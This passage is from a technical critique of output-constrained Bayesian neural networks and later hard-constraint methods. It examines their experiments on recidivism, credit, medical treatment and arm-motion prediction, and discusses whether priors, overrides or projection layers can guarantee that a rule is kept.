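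Yang and colleagues expected accuracy to fall because they regard COMPAS's ratings as biased, and a model that corrects a biased label will disagree with it more often. This is reasonable, but it means accuracy can't show whether the new predictions are good. According to *Demo*, in the documentation of the fairness-audit toolkit Responsibly, COMPAS rated 1,144 of the 6,172 defendants "High". The accuracy and F1 scores in the table imply that they used this category alone as their "high-risk" label. A model that never predicted "high-risk" would then have an accuracy of 0.815, higher than both OC-BNNs. Accuracy measured against new arrests would have been more useful, since the constraint uses those as the ground truth.

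### When the data and the rule disagree

The COMPAS constraint moved predictions far from the training labels, while the 2019 blood-pressure rule hardly changed them when the data included real patients. Yang and colleagues say that whether the constraint or the data has more influence depends on the network's capacity, the amount of data and the settings of the prior. They attribute the constraint's success in the hiring example to the small dataset.

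A large enough network may also fit both the constraint and the data that contradict it. The BNN did this with noisy data in another of their toy examples, and they describe the result as overfitting. In a hospital, a network like this could follow the rule at the sampled inputs but fit the contrary records close by, so that two nearly identical patients received different recommendations.

It is therefore important to decide beforehand whether the rule or the records should take precedence. The rule should override biased records, but if the expert is mistaken, the records could reveal the error.

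### Credit for young borrowers

The third experiment uses Give Me Some Credit, a public dataset of about 133,000 borrowers, labelled by whether they ran into serious financial trouble. Yang and colleagues studied recourse, meaning how much a person would have to change to get a better decision from a model. They looked at credit utilisation, the share of a borrower's available credit that is in use, which a young adult might reduce to improve a prediction.

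They defined the effort of recourse for borrowers under 35 as the average utilisation of those the model predicts will get into trouble minus the average utilisation of those it predicts will not. They compared three models and calculated a "ground truth" effort of 0.287 from the borrowers' real outcomes.

- A baseline BNN trained on everyone had an effort of 0.419 and an accuracy of 0.890.
- A baseline BNN trained only on borrowers aged 35 or over had an effort of 0.529 and an accuracy of 0.871.
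- An OC-BNN with the rule "for young adults, predict no financial distress even if utilisation is high" had an effort of 0.379 and an accuracy of 0.895.

The OC-BNN came closest to the ground-truth effort with no loss of overall accuracy. But effort here is a difference between group averages, which doesn't measure what any one borrower would have to do. Someone whose missed payments are the main reason for a bad prediction could cut utilisation to the other group's average and still get the same result. The rule also shrinks the difference almost directly, because it moves young people with high utilisation into the "no distress" group and so raises that group's average. A stronger version of the rule could push the effort below the true value of 0.287.

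Overall accuracy is a weak test here. The reported scores imply that at most about 13% of the 10,000 test borrowers got into trouble, so a model can gain accuracy simply by predicting trouble less often. The F1 score fell slightly, from 0.355 for the baseline trained on everyone to 0.350 for the OC-BNN. The F1 formula implies that the OC-BNN had about 70 fewer false alarms than that baseline but missed about 20 more borrowers who got into trouble. Only about 1,500 of the test borrowers were under 35, and the authors don't report accuracy for them separately.

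Yang and colleagues class the credit rule with the medical ones, as extra information for a region where data are sparse, but it looks more like a policy of not holding high utilisation against young people. A doctor who says that patients with high lactate need treatment is making a claim about them that evidence could refute. The claim that young people with high utilisation will not get into financial trouble conflicts with the ground truth in their own data, where higher utilisation is weakly associated with more distress. Someone could defend a softer version of the claim as knowledge, for example by showing that high utilisation is a weaker sign of distress in people whose credit limits are still low.

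A lender may have good reasons for such a decision, but building it into the prior changes what the model's output means. A Bayesian prior is supposed to express beliefs, so that the predictive distribution can serve as an estimate of risk. If the prior includes how the lender should act, a low predicted risk may reflect that policy rather than the borrower's chance of repaying. The lender could instead keep the best available risk estimate and apply the policy when deciding on the loan, where everyone can see its cost.

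### Predicting arm movements

The OC-BNN lost the most accuracy with the constraint it satisfied best. In the 2019 workshop paper, Yang and colleagues predicted four shoulder angles during reaching movements, 20 frames (a sixth of a second) ahead. They trained on only 243 moments from five movements and tested on 142 moments from five others. They added random noise to the test angles to imitate training a model in a motion-capture laboratory and then using it with cheap wearable sensors.

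The baseline BNN gave an average of 18.4% of its predictive probability to angles that the constraint ruled out, and the OC-BNN reduced this to 0.0%. But the typical size of the test error (the root-mean-square error) rose from 7.3 to 12.1. The log likelihood of the test data, which is higher when a model gives more probability to what happened, fell from 101 to −684. The authors nevertheless called the two models' predictive performance "similar".

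A correct constraint shouldn't need to make predictions this much worse. Error on the training data also rose, from 0.93 to 1.25, which suggests that the authors set the penalty's strength, γ, too high (10,000) for such a small dataset. An OC-BNN can keep every prediction within the possible range and still predict the wrong angle.

Yang and colleagues also took the limits from the data rather than from an expert, using the extremes across all recorded motions, apparently including the test movements. However, they cite a study of shoulder anatomy that could have supplied limits independently.

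### What the experiments left out

Reviewer 1 of the paper by Yang and colleagues called the experiments "in general excellent", and they cover an unusually wide range of tasks for a paper on BNN priors. But the results tables in both papers give a single number for each measurement, with no error bars, even though training starts from random values and a second run would give somewhat different results.

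The 2020 medical results suggest how large this variation between runs may be. Training accuracy rose from 0.713 to 0.735 with the rules, even though the rules concerned patients outside the range of the training data and had no obvious way to improve predictions for those inside it. If two runs can differ by two percentage points for reasons unrelated to the rules, the half-point gain in the credit experiment is very weak evidence that the rules helped. The drop in medical violations from 0.783 to 0.136 is too large for such variation to explain.

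Neither paper tests constraints written by experts. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that an expert could specify a constraint wrongly, or even maliciously, and suggest making constraints public so that others can review them. They did not test this safeguard or measure how much harm a wrong medical rule would do. Researchers could ask several doctors to write rules for the same task, each choosing their own threshold for "high lactate", and train an OC-BNN on each set. Comparing the predictions with real patients' outcomes in the constrained regions would show how much the doctors disagree and whether their rules improve the model.

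## Can the method guarantee that a rule is kept, and do later methods do better?

The conditional prior cannot guarantee that a trained network keeps a rule. It gives a network that breaks the rule a very low but nonzero score, so the network keeps some probability in the posterior. Enough contrary data can then outweigh the prior, as happened in the 2019 blood-pressure experiment. A network can also follow the rule at all T sampled inputs and break it between them.

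Small violations appear even in the toy problems of Yang and colleagues. A few of the 50 networks cut through the box in the forbidden-box example. Yang and colleagues attribute a similar failure in the narrow-gap example to Stein variational gradient descent, which pushes its particles as far apart as it can in weight space.

A prior could instead give zero probability to every network that breaks the rule. Yang and colleagues considered this but called it numerically unstable, particularly for inference methods that follow gradients. Those methods use the logarithm of the prior, which would be minus infinity for every forbidden network, leaving no gradient to follow.

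### Discarding the networks that break the rule

Yang and colleagues' remedy is rejection sampling, in which they draw networks from the trained posterior, check each one against the rule and discard those that fail. They tested this on the forbidden box with 100 networks from each model. All the baseline networks failed, but only 4% of the OC-BNN's networks failed, even though its prior had used just five sampled inputs. The soft prior therefore makes rejection sampling practical, since filtering the baseline would leave no networks to predict with.

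A program can check a network at only finitely many inputs, so passing the check doesn't prove that the network obeys the rule between them. If the network takes a single number as input, a limit on its slope can provide that proof. Suppose the program checks inputs 0.001 apart and the network's slope is never steeper than 10. Every input is then within 0.0005 of a checked one, so the output can differ from a checked output by at most 0.005. If the output is more than 0.005 outside the forbidden box at every checked input, it is also outside the box at every input in between. Yang and colleagues don't report such a calculation.

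The same approach fails for the medical network because it has eight inputs, and a grid with 100 values for each would have 10¹⁶ points. Random checks take less computation but give a weaker guarantee. If a network passes at 5,000 random points, an engineer can be 95% confident that it fails in less than about 0.06% of the region, but ε-satisfaction depends on the worst point, which the checks may have missed.

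Yang and colleagues also didn't try rejection sampling on the medical task, where it would probably have worked less well. At each of the roughly 680 sampled points where the OC-BNN's averaged prediction broke a rule, at least one of the averaged networks must have favoured "no action", and probably many did. Rejection sampling keeps a network only if it follows the rules everywhere, so it might have kept few networks or none.

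### What the reviewers asked for

Reviewer 2 of the paper by Yang and colleagues wanted a theoretical guarantee, such as an upper bound on ε that depends on the number of data points. The published paper has no such bound. With this prior, no bound could hold for every dataset, because a flexible enough network will fit a large enough set of records that contradict the rule. A useful bound would have to depend on how strongly the data contradict the rule, how many inputs are sampled, and how quickly the network's output can change between them.

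Reviewer 1 had noted the lack of rival methods, and Reviewer 3 wanted a comparison with hard constraints. Yang and colleagues justify using only an ordinary BNN as the baseline by saying that theirs is the first work of its kind for BNN classification. That explains why they had no Bayesian rival to run on the medical data, but not why they left out simpler, non-Bayesian ways to enforce a rule.

### A plain override

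The simplest of these is an override. The hospital trains an ordinary BNN and adds one line of code that outputs "treat" whenever lactate is high and bicarbonate is low, whatever the network predicts. In the 2020 medical experiment, overrides for the two rules would have cut the baseline's violation fraction to zero, compared with 0.136 for the OC-BNN. The overrides would not have changed any prediction outside the constrained region.

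The hard version of the OC-BNN is the same thing for a rule like the doctor's. Yang and colleagues define an idealised predictive distribution by setting the probability of every forbidden output to zero and rescaling the rest to add up to one. With two classes, removing "no action" leaves "treat" with probability one, whatever the network predicted and whether or not its prior contained the rule.

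Unlike an override, a prior can also affect predictions for patients just outside the rule's threshold. Suppose the baseline gives a 20% probability of treatment to a patient whose lactate is just below the threshold. With an override, a tiny rise in lactate moves that probability from 20% to 100%. The conditional prior changes the function itself, and because the network is smooth, the probability should start to rise before the threshold. The uncertainty also changes gradually, as in the gap example.

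An override is also harder to define for numerical outputs. If a rule forbids outputs from 1 to 2.5 and the network predicts 1.8, someone has to decide whether to replace it with a value above or below that range. The OC-BNN finds functions on both sides of the range that fit the data.

Whether the effect on nearby patients is an improvement depends on the patients. A doctor who chose the threshold carefully may not want the rule to spread beyond it, and Reviewer 1 complained about this kind of spread in the toy problem with three classes. Yang and colleagues could have tested whether the spread helps by comparing the OC-BNN with an overridden baseline on real patients just outside the thresholds. Without that comparison, the medical experiment doesn't show that the prior is worth the extra work.

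### Tuning the strength of several rules

Huang, Pang and colleagues (2022), in *Posterior Regularized Bayesian Neural Network Incorporating Soft and Hard Knowledge Constraints*, put the constraint on the posterior instead of the prior. For each rule i, they define a function fᵢ that is zero when a prediction obeys the rule and negative when it doesn't. Training must then find a distribution over the weights that fits the data and makes the average of every fᵢ zero. Since fᵢ is never positive, its average can be zero only if practically every network drawn from that distribution obeys the rule.

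They enforce this with an augmented Lagrangian, a standard technique for optimisation under constraints. Each rule has a weight sᵢ, which sets how much a violation costs, and there is an additional penalty on the square of the violation. During training, the algorithm repeatedly updates the weight:

sᵢ ← max(0, sᵢ − ρᵢ · average of fᵢ)

A broken rule has a negative average, so its weight rises, and larger violations raise it faster. The step size ρᵢ also grows slowly, for example by 0.5% per update. The engineer therefore doesn't have to guess how strict each rule should be.

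Huang and colleagues tested the method on a rising curve, with noisy training data for inputs from 0.1 to 0.65 and test inputs up to 1. The predictions had to stay above zero, stay below a given upper curve, and never fall as the input rose. An ordinary BNN exceeded the upper limit at 77 of 200 test points. They tried the OC-BNN with six sets of weights for the rules, and it broke at least one rule with each. With five sets, the predictions fell at 83 to 86 points. With the sixth, which put the most weight on the rising trend, they exceeded the upper limit at 67. Huang and colleagues' own method broke no rule at any point, and its mean squared error was 0.0052, compared with 0.0083 for the best OC-BNN.

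The comparison is less decisive than these counts suggest. Huang and colleagues had to adapt the OC-BNN to run it, because it constrains outputs and the rule "never falls" concerns the slope. They also replaced its score with exp(c₁f₁ + c₂f₂ + c₃f₃), where the c's are fixed weights. In the best OC-BNN, the violations were tiny, with an average size of 0.0004.

The adapted OC-BNN is also mathematically the same as the soft version of their own method. Variational inference (the family of methods that includes Bayes by Backprop) with the prior p(w) · exp(Σ cᵢfᵢ) minimises

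KL(q ‖ p) − E[log likelihood] − Σ cᵢ · E[fᵢ] + constant

Here q is the fitted distribution over the network's weights, E is an average over q, and KL measures how far q is from the ordinary prior p. Without the constant, this is the objective for their soft constraints. The hard version adds the squared penalty and chooses the rules' weights automatically. It ended with rule weights of about 4, 14 and 6, whereas the weight on the upper limit was never above 2 in the six OC-BNN settings. Huang and colleagues don't report running the OC-BNN with the weights their algorithm found, which might have given a similar result. So the test is good evidence that choosing the weights of several rules by hand is difficult, but weaker evidence against putting rules in the prior.

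### The same medical rules with a learned prior

Sam, Pukdee and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Neural Networks with Domain Knowledge Priors*, cover a wider range of knowledge. They express it as a loss φ, which is zero when a network agrees with the knowledge at an input and grows as it departs from it. The loss can measure the gap in hiring rates between two groups, how much an image classifier relies on the background, or how much energy a predicted pendulum gains from nowhere. They then learn a prior q by maximising

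E[−Σ φ(w, xᵢ)² / 2τ²] − KL(q ‖ p)

over a set of unlabelled inputs xᵢ, where a smaller τ makes the knowledge count for more. Like the amortised prior of Yang and colleagues, the result can serve for several datasets. But the second term penalises q for moving far from the ordinary prior, which stops the spread of the weights from shrinking to nothing. The amortised prior has no such term.

One of their tests repeats the 2020 medical task, with the same two rules, on MIMIC-IV, a newer version of the intensive-care database. For patients covered by a rule, the loss is the amount by which the network's output falls short of one. Networks drawn from the ordinary prior had an average loss of 0.2867, while those drawn from the learned prior had 0.0006, so they followed the rules almost completely. After training on patient records, however, the loss was 0.1624 with the ordinary prior and 0.1619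 with the learned one, a difference no larger than the standard error of either figure.

Sam and colleagues explain that the rules overlap with much of what an ordinary BNN already learns from the training labels. This accounts for the fall from 0.2867 to 0.1624 without any rules, but not for the rise from 0.0006 to 0.1619 with them. Training on the records must have moved the networks away from the rules, presumably because staff often didn't treat patients whom the rules covered. In Sam and colleagues' image task, where the labels don't directly train the network to ignore the background, the learned prior cut the loss after training from 1.06 to 0.44.

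Sam and colleagues tested only their own prior. They call the OC-BNN a special case of their framework but didn't run it, and their prior could be weaker than one equivalent to 40 imaginary patients at every sampled input. Still, their result and the 2019 blood-pressure experiment both show that a prior can contain a medical rule almost perfectly before training and have almost no effect afterwards.

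### Building the rule into the network

Most recent work on hard constraints avoids this problem by changing the network's output instead of its weights. A projection layer, placed after the last ordinary layer, replaces each output with the nearest one that obeys the constraints. The data can't override the constraints, because every setting of the weights produces an allowed output.

For the doctor's rule, the layer is very simple. If the rule is that the probability of treatment must be at least 0.95 in the constrained region, the nearest allowed value to a prediction p is

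max(p, 0.95)

If every network in a BNN has this layer, the average of their outputs is also at least 0.95 at every input in the region. This lets the engineer set ε to 0.05 in advance, which the conditional prior doesn't allow. But the layer is only a milder override, with the same weakness at the threshold.

Projection is more useful when correcting one output means adjusting others because a constraint ties them together. In *End-to-End Probabilistic Framework for Learning with Hard Constraints*, Utkarsh, Maddix and colleagues (2025) apply it to predictions with uncertainty, such as regional forecasts that must add up to the national total. Their projection layer handles linear and nonlinear equations, as well as convex inequalities (those whose allowed outputs form a region without dents or holes). For linear equations, a formula gives the corrected mean and spread exactly. For nonlinear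 equations, each projected sample obeys the constraint, but the formula for the spread is only approximate.

On the hardest of Utkarsh and colleagues' four problems with linear constraints, a soft penalty reduced the average constraint error only from 0.180 to 0.167, while projection reduced it to zero. Their tests covered forecasts and physical simulations, but not if-then rules for classification.

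*Learning with Embedded Linear Equality Constraints via Variational Bayesian Inference* (Marsh, Chachuat and del Rio Chanona, 2026) stays closer to the OC-BNN, because it uses a BNN and lets the data influence how strictly a constraint applies. It treats each linear equation as a noisy measurement with a value of zero, and updates the network's prediction on that measurement. The equation holds exactly only as the assumed noise, or tolerance, goes to zero. In a test on a simulated battery, the learned tolerance became very small for the voltage equation but stayed large for the energy equation. The energy tolerance finished almost exactly where its prior had put it, so the data seem to have had little effect on it, although Marsh and colleagues present the results as the model learning how reliable each equation is. The method doesn't cover inequalities or if-then rules.

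Other constraints have no formula for the nearest allowed output. In *HardNet++*, Goertzen, Alim and colleagues (2026) approach it in small steps, replacing the curved constraints with linear approximations at each step. They prove that violations shrink towards zero under certain smoothness conditions. In a test of steering a vehicle around an obstacle, the largest violation of the obstacle-avoidance constraint was 0.006 after 500 steps, compared with 0.045 for a soft penalty. The constraints' limits can depend on the input, so they could express the doctor's rule as a minimum probability. However, the method doesn't estimate uncertainty, and Goertzen and colleagues didn't test it on classification.

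*Enforcing Hard Linear Constraints in Deep Learning Models with Decision Rules* (2025) describes a method that avoids searching for the nearest point. The method mixes the output of a network trained for the task with that of a second, "safe" network, using enough of the second to satisfy the constraints. It handles linear constraints that vary with the input, so it can also enforce a minimum probability for some patients.

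Claims of guaranteed constraint satisfaction in this literature need checking. In *Constraint-Aware Neurosymbolic Uncertainty Quantification with Bayesian Deep Learning for Scientific Discovery*, Alam, Uddin and Pasha (2026) combine a BNN with a projection layer that they say guarantees satisfaction, but they report that only 99.2% of constraints hold, possibly because the layer replaces nonlinear constraints with linear approximations.

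### If-then rules about classes

Logical rules need different layers, because a class label can't move gradually towards an allowed value. *Synthetic Neurosymbolic Task Generation with Controlled Constraint Complexity* (2026) explains one such layer, CCN+, which corrects the labels one at a time in a fixed order. For a rule like "if the prediction includes a vasopressor, it must also include treatment", CCN+ leaves the first label alone and raises the second if necessary. After the last correction, the whole set of labels obeys the rules. *Casper* (2026) presents a projection layer with the same kind of guarantee for labels with more than two values, such as an object's shape, colour and size.

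Both layers handle rules that connect one predicted label to another. The doctor's rule instead connects measurements to a label, and *DisjunctiveNet* (2026) is the closest match for it. Its projection layer accepts rules that depend on the input and mix logic with numbers. The layer satisfies these rules exactly, during and after training, whenever some output can satisfy them all. One test classified cells using rules about marker genes, whose activity indicates the type of cell. The layer improved both accuracy and compliance with the rules when training data were scarce, though making the rules stricter eventually reduced accuracy.

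These methods meet the reviewers' demand for a guarantee better than the OC-BNN does. The prior is still useful, because a layer that corrects outputs inside the constrained region doesn't directly change predictions for patients just outside it. An engineer could use the prior to shape the function around the region and an override or projection layer to enforce the rule inside it.

### When the rule itself is wrong

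A stronger guarantee makes a bad rule more dangerous. If the 2019 blood-pressure rule had been harmful and the staff had been right to depart from it, the soft prior would have let the network learn from their records, while an override would have enforced the rule regardless of them.

Soft priors have their own problem with bad rules, which is that they can hide a contradiction. Suppose one doctor's rule requires "treat" for a certain patient and another's requires "no action". With the settings from the medical experiment, the two scores multiply to

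p³⁹(1 − p) · p(1 − p)³⁹ = p⁴⁰(1 − p)⁴⁰

This peaks at p = 0.5, so the OC-BNN would predict a roughly even chance of treatment, and the engineer would get no warning that the rules conflict. A hard method can't satisfy both rules, so the conflict is easier to detect.

Yang and colleagues propose public review as a safeguard against wrong or malicious constraints. This suits rules that people can read, but reviewers would need more than the wording. They would need the thresholds, the strength of the score and the number of sampled inputs, because these determine how much evidence it takes to overrule the rule. They would also need to know who falls in the constrained region, since a lending rule that never mentions race can still single out one group if it applies to certain postcodes.

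Sam and colleagues want organisations to publish learned priors that others can use without access to the original knowledge, partly because one hospital's clinical rules may be private. This would make such review harder, because a second hospital would receive a distribution over thousands of weights. It could probe the resulting network with test patients but could not read the rule.

An override is easier to audit than an OC-BNN. The hospital can record the network's prediction each time the rule replaces it, and later compare both with what happened to the patient. An OC-BNN spreads the rule's influence through all the weights, so the hospital would have to train a second network without the rule to find out which recommendations the rule had changed.
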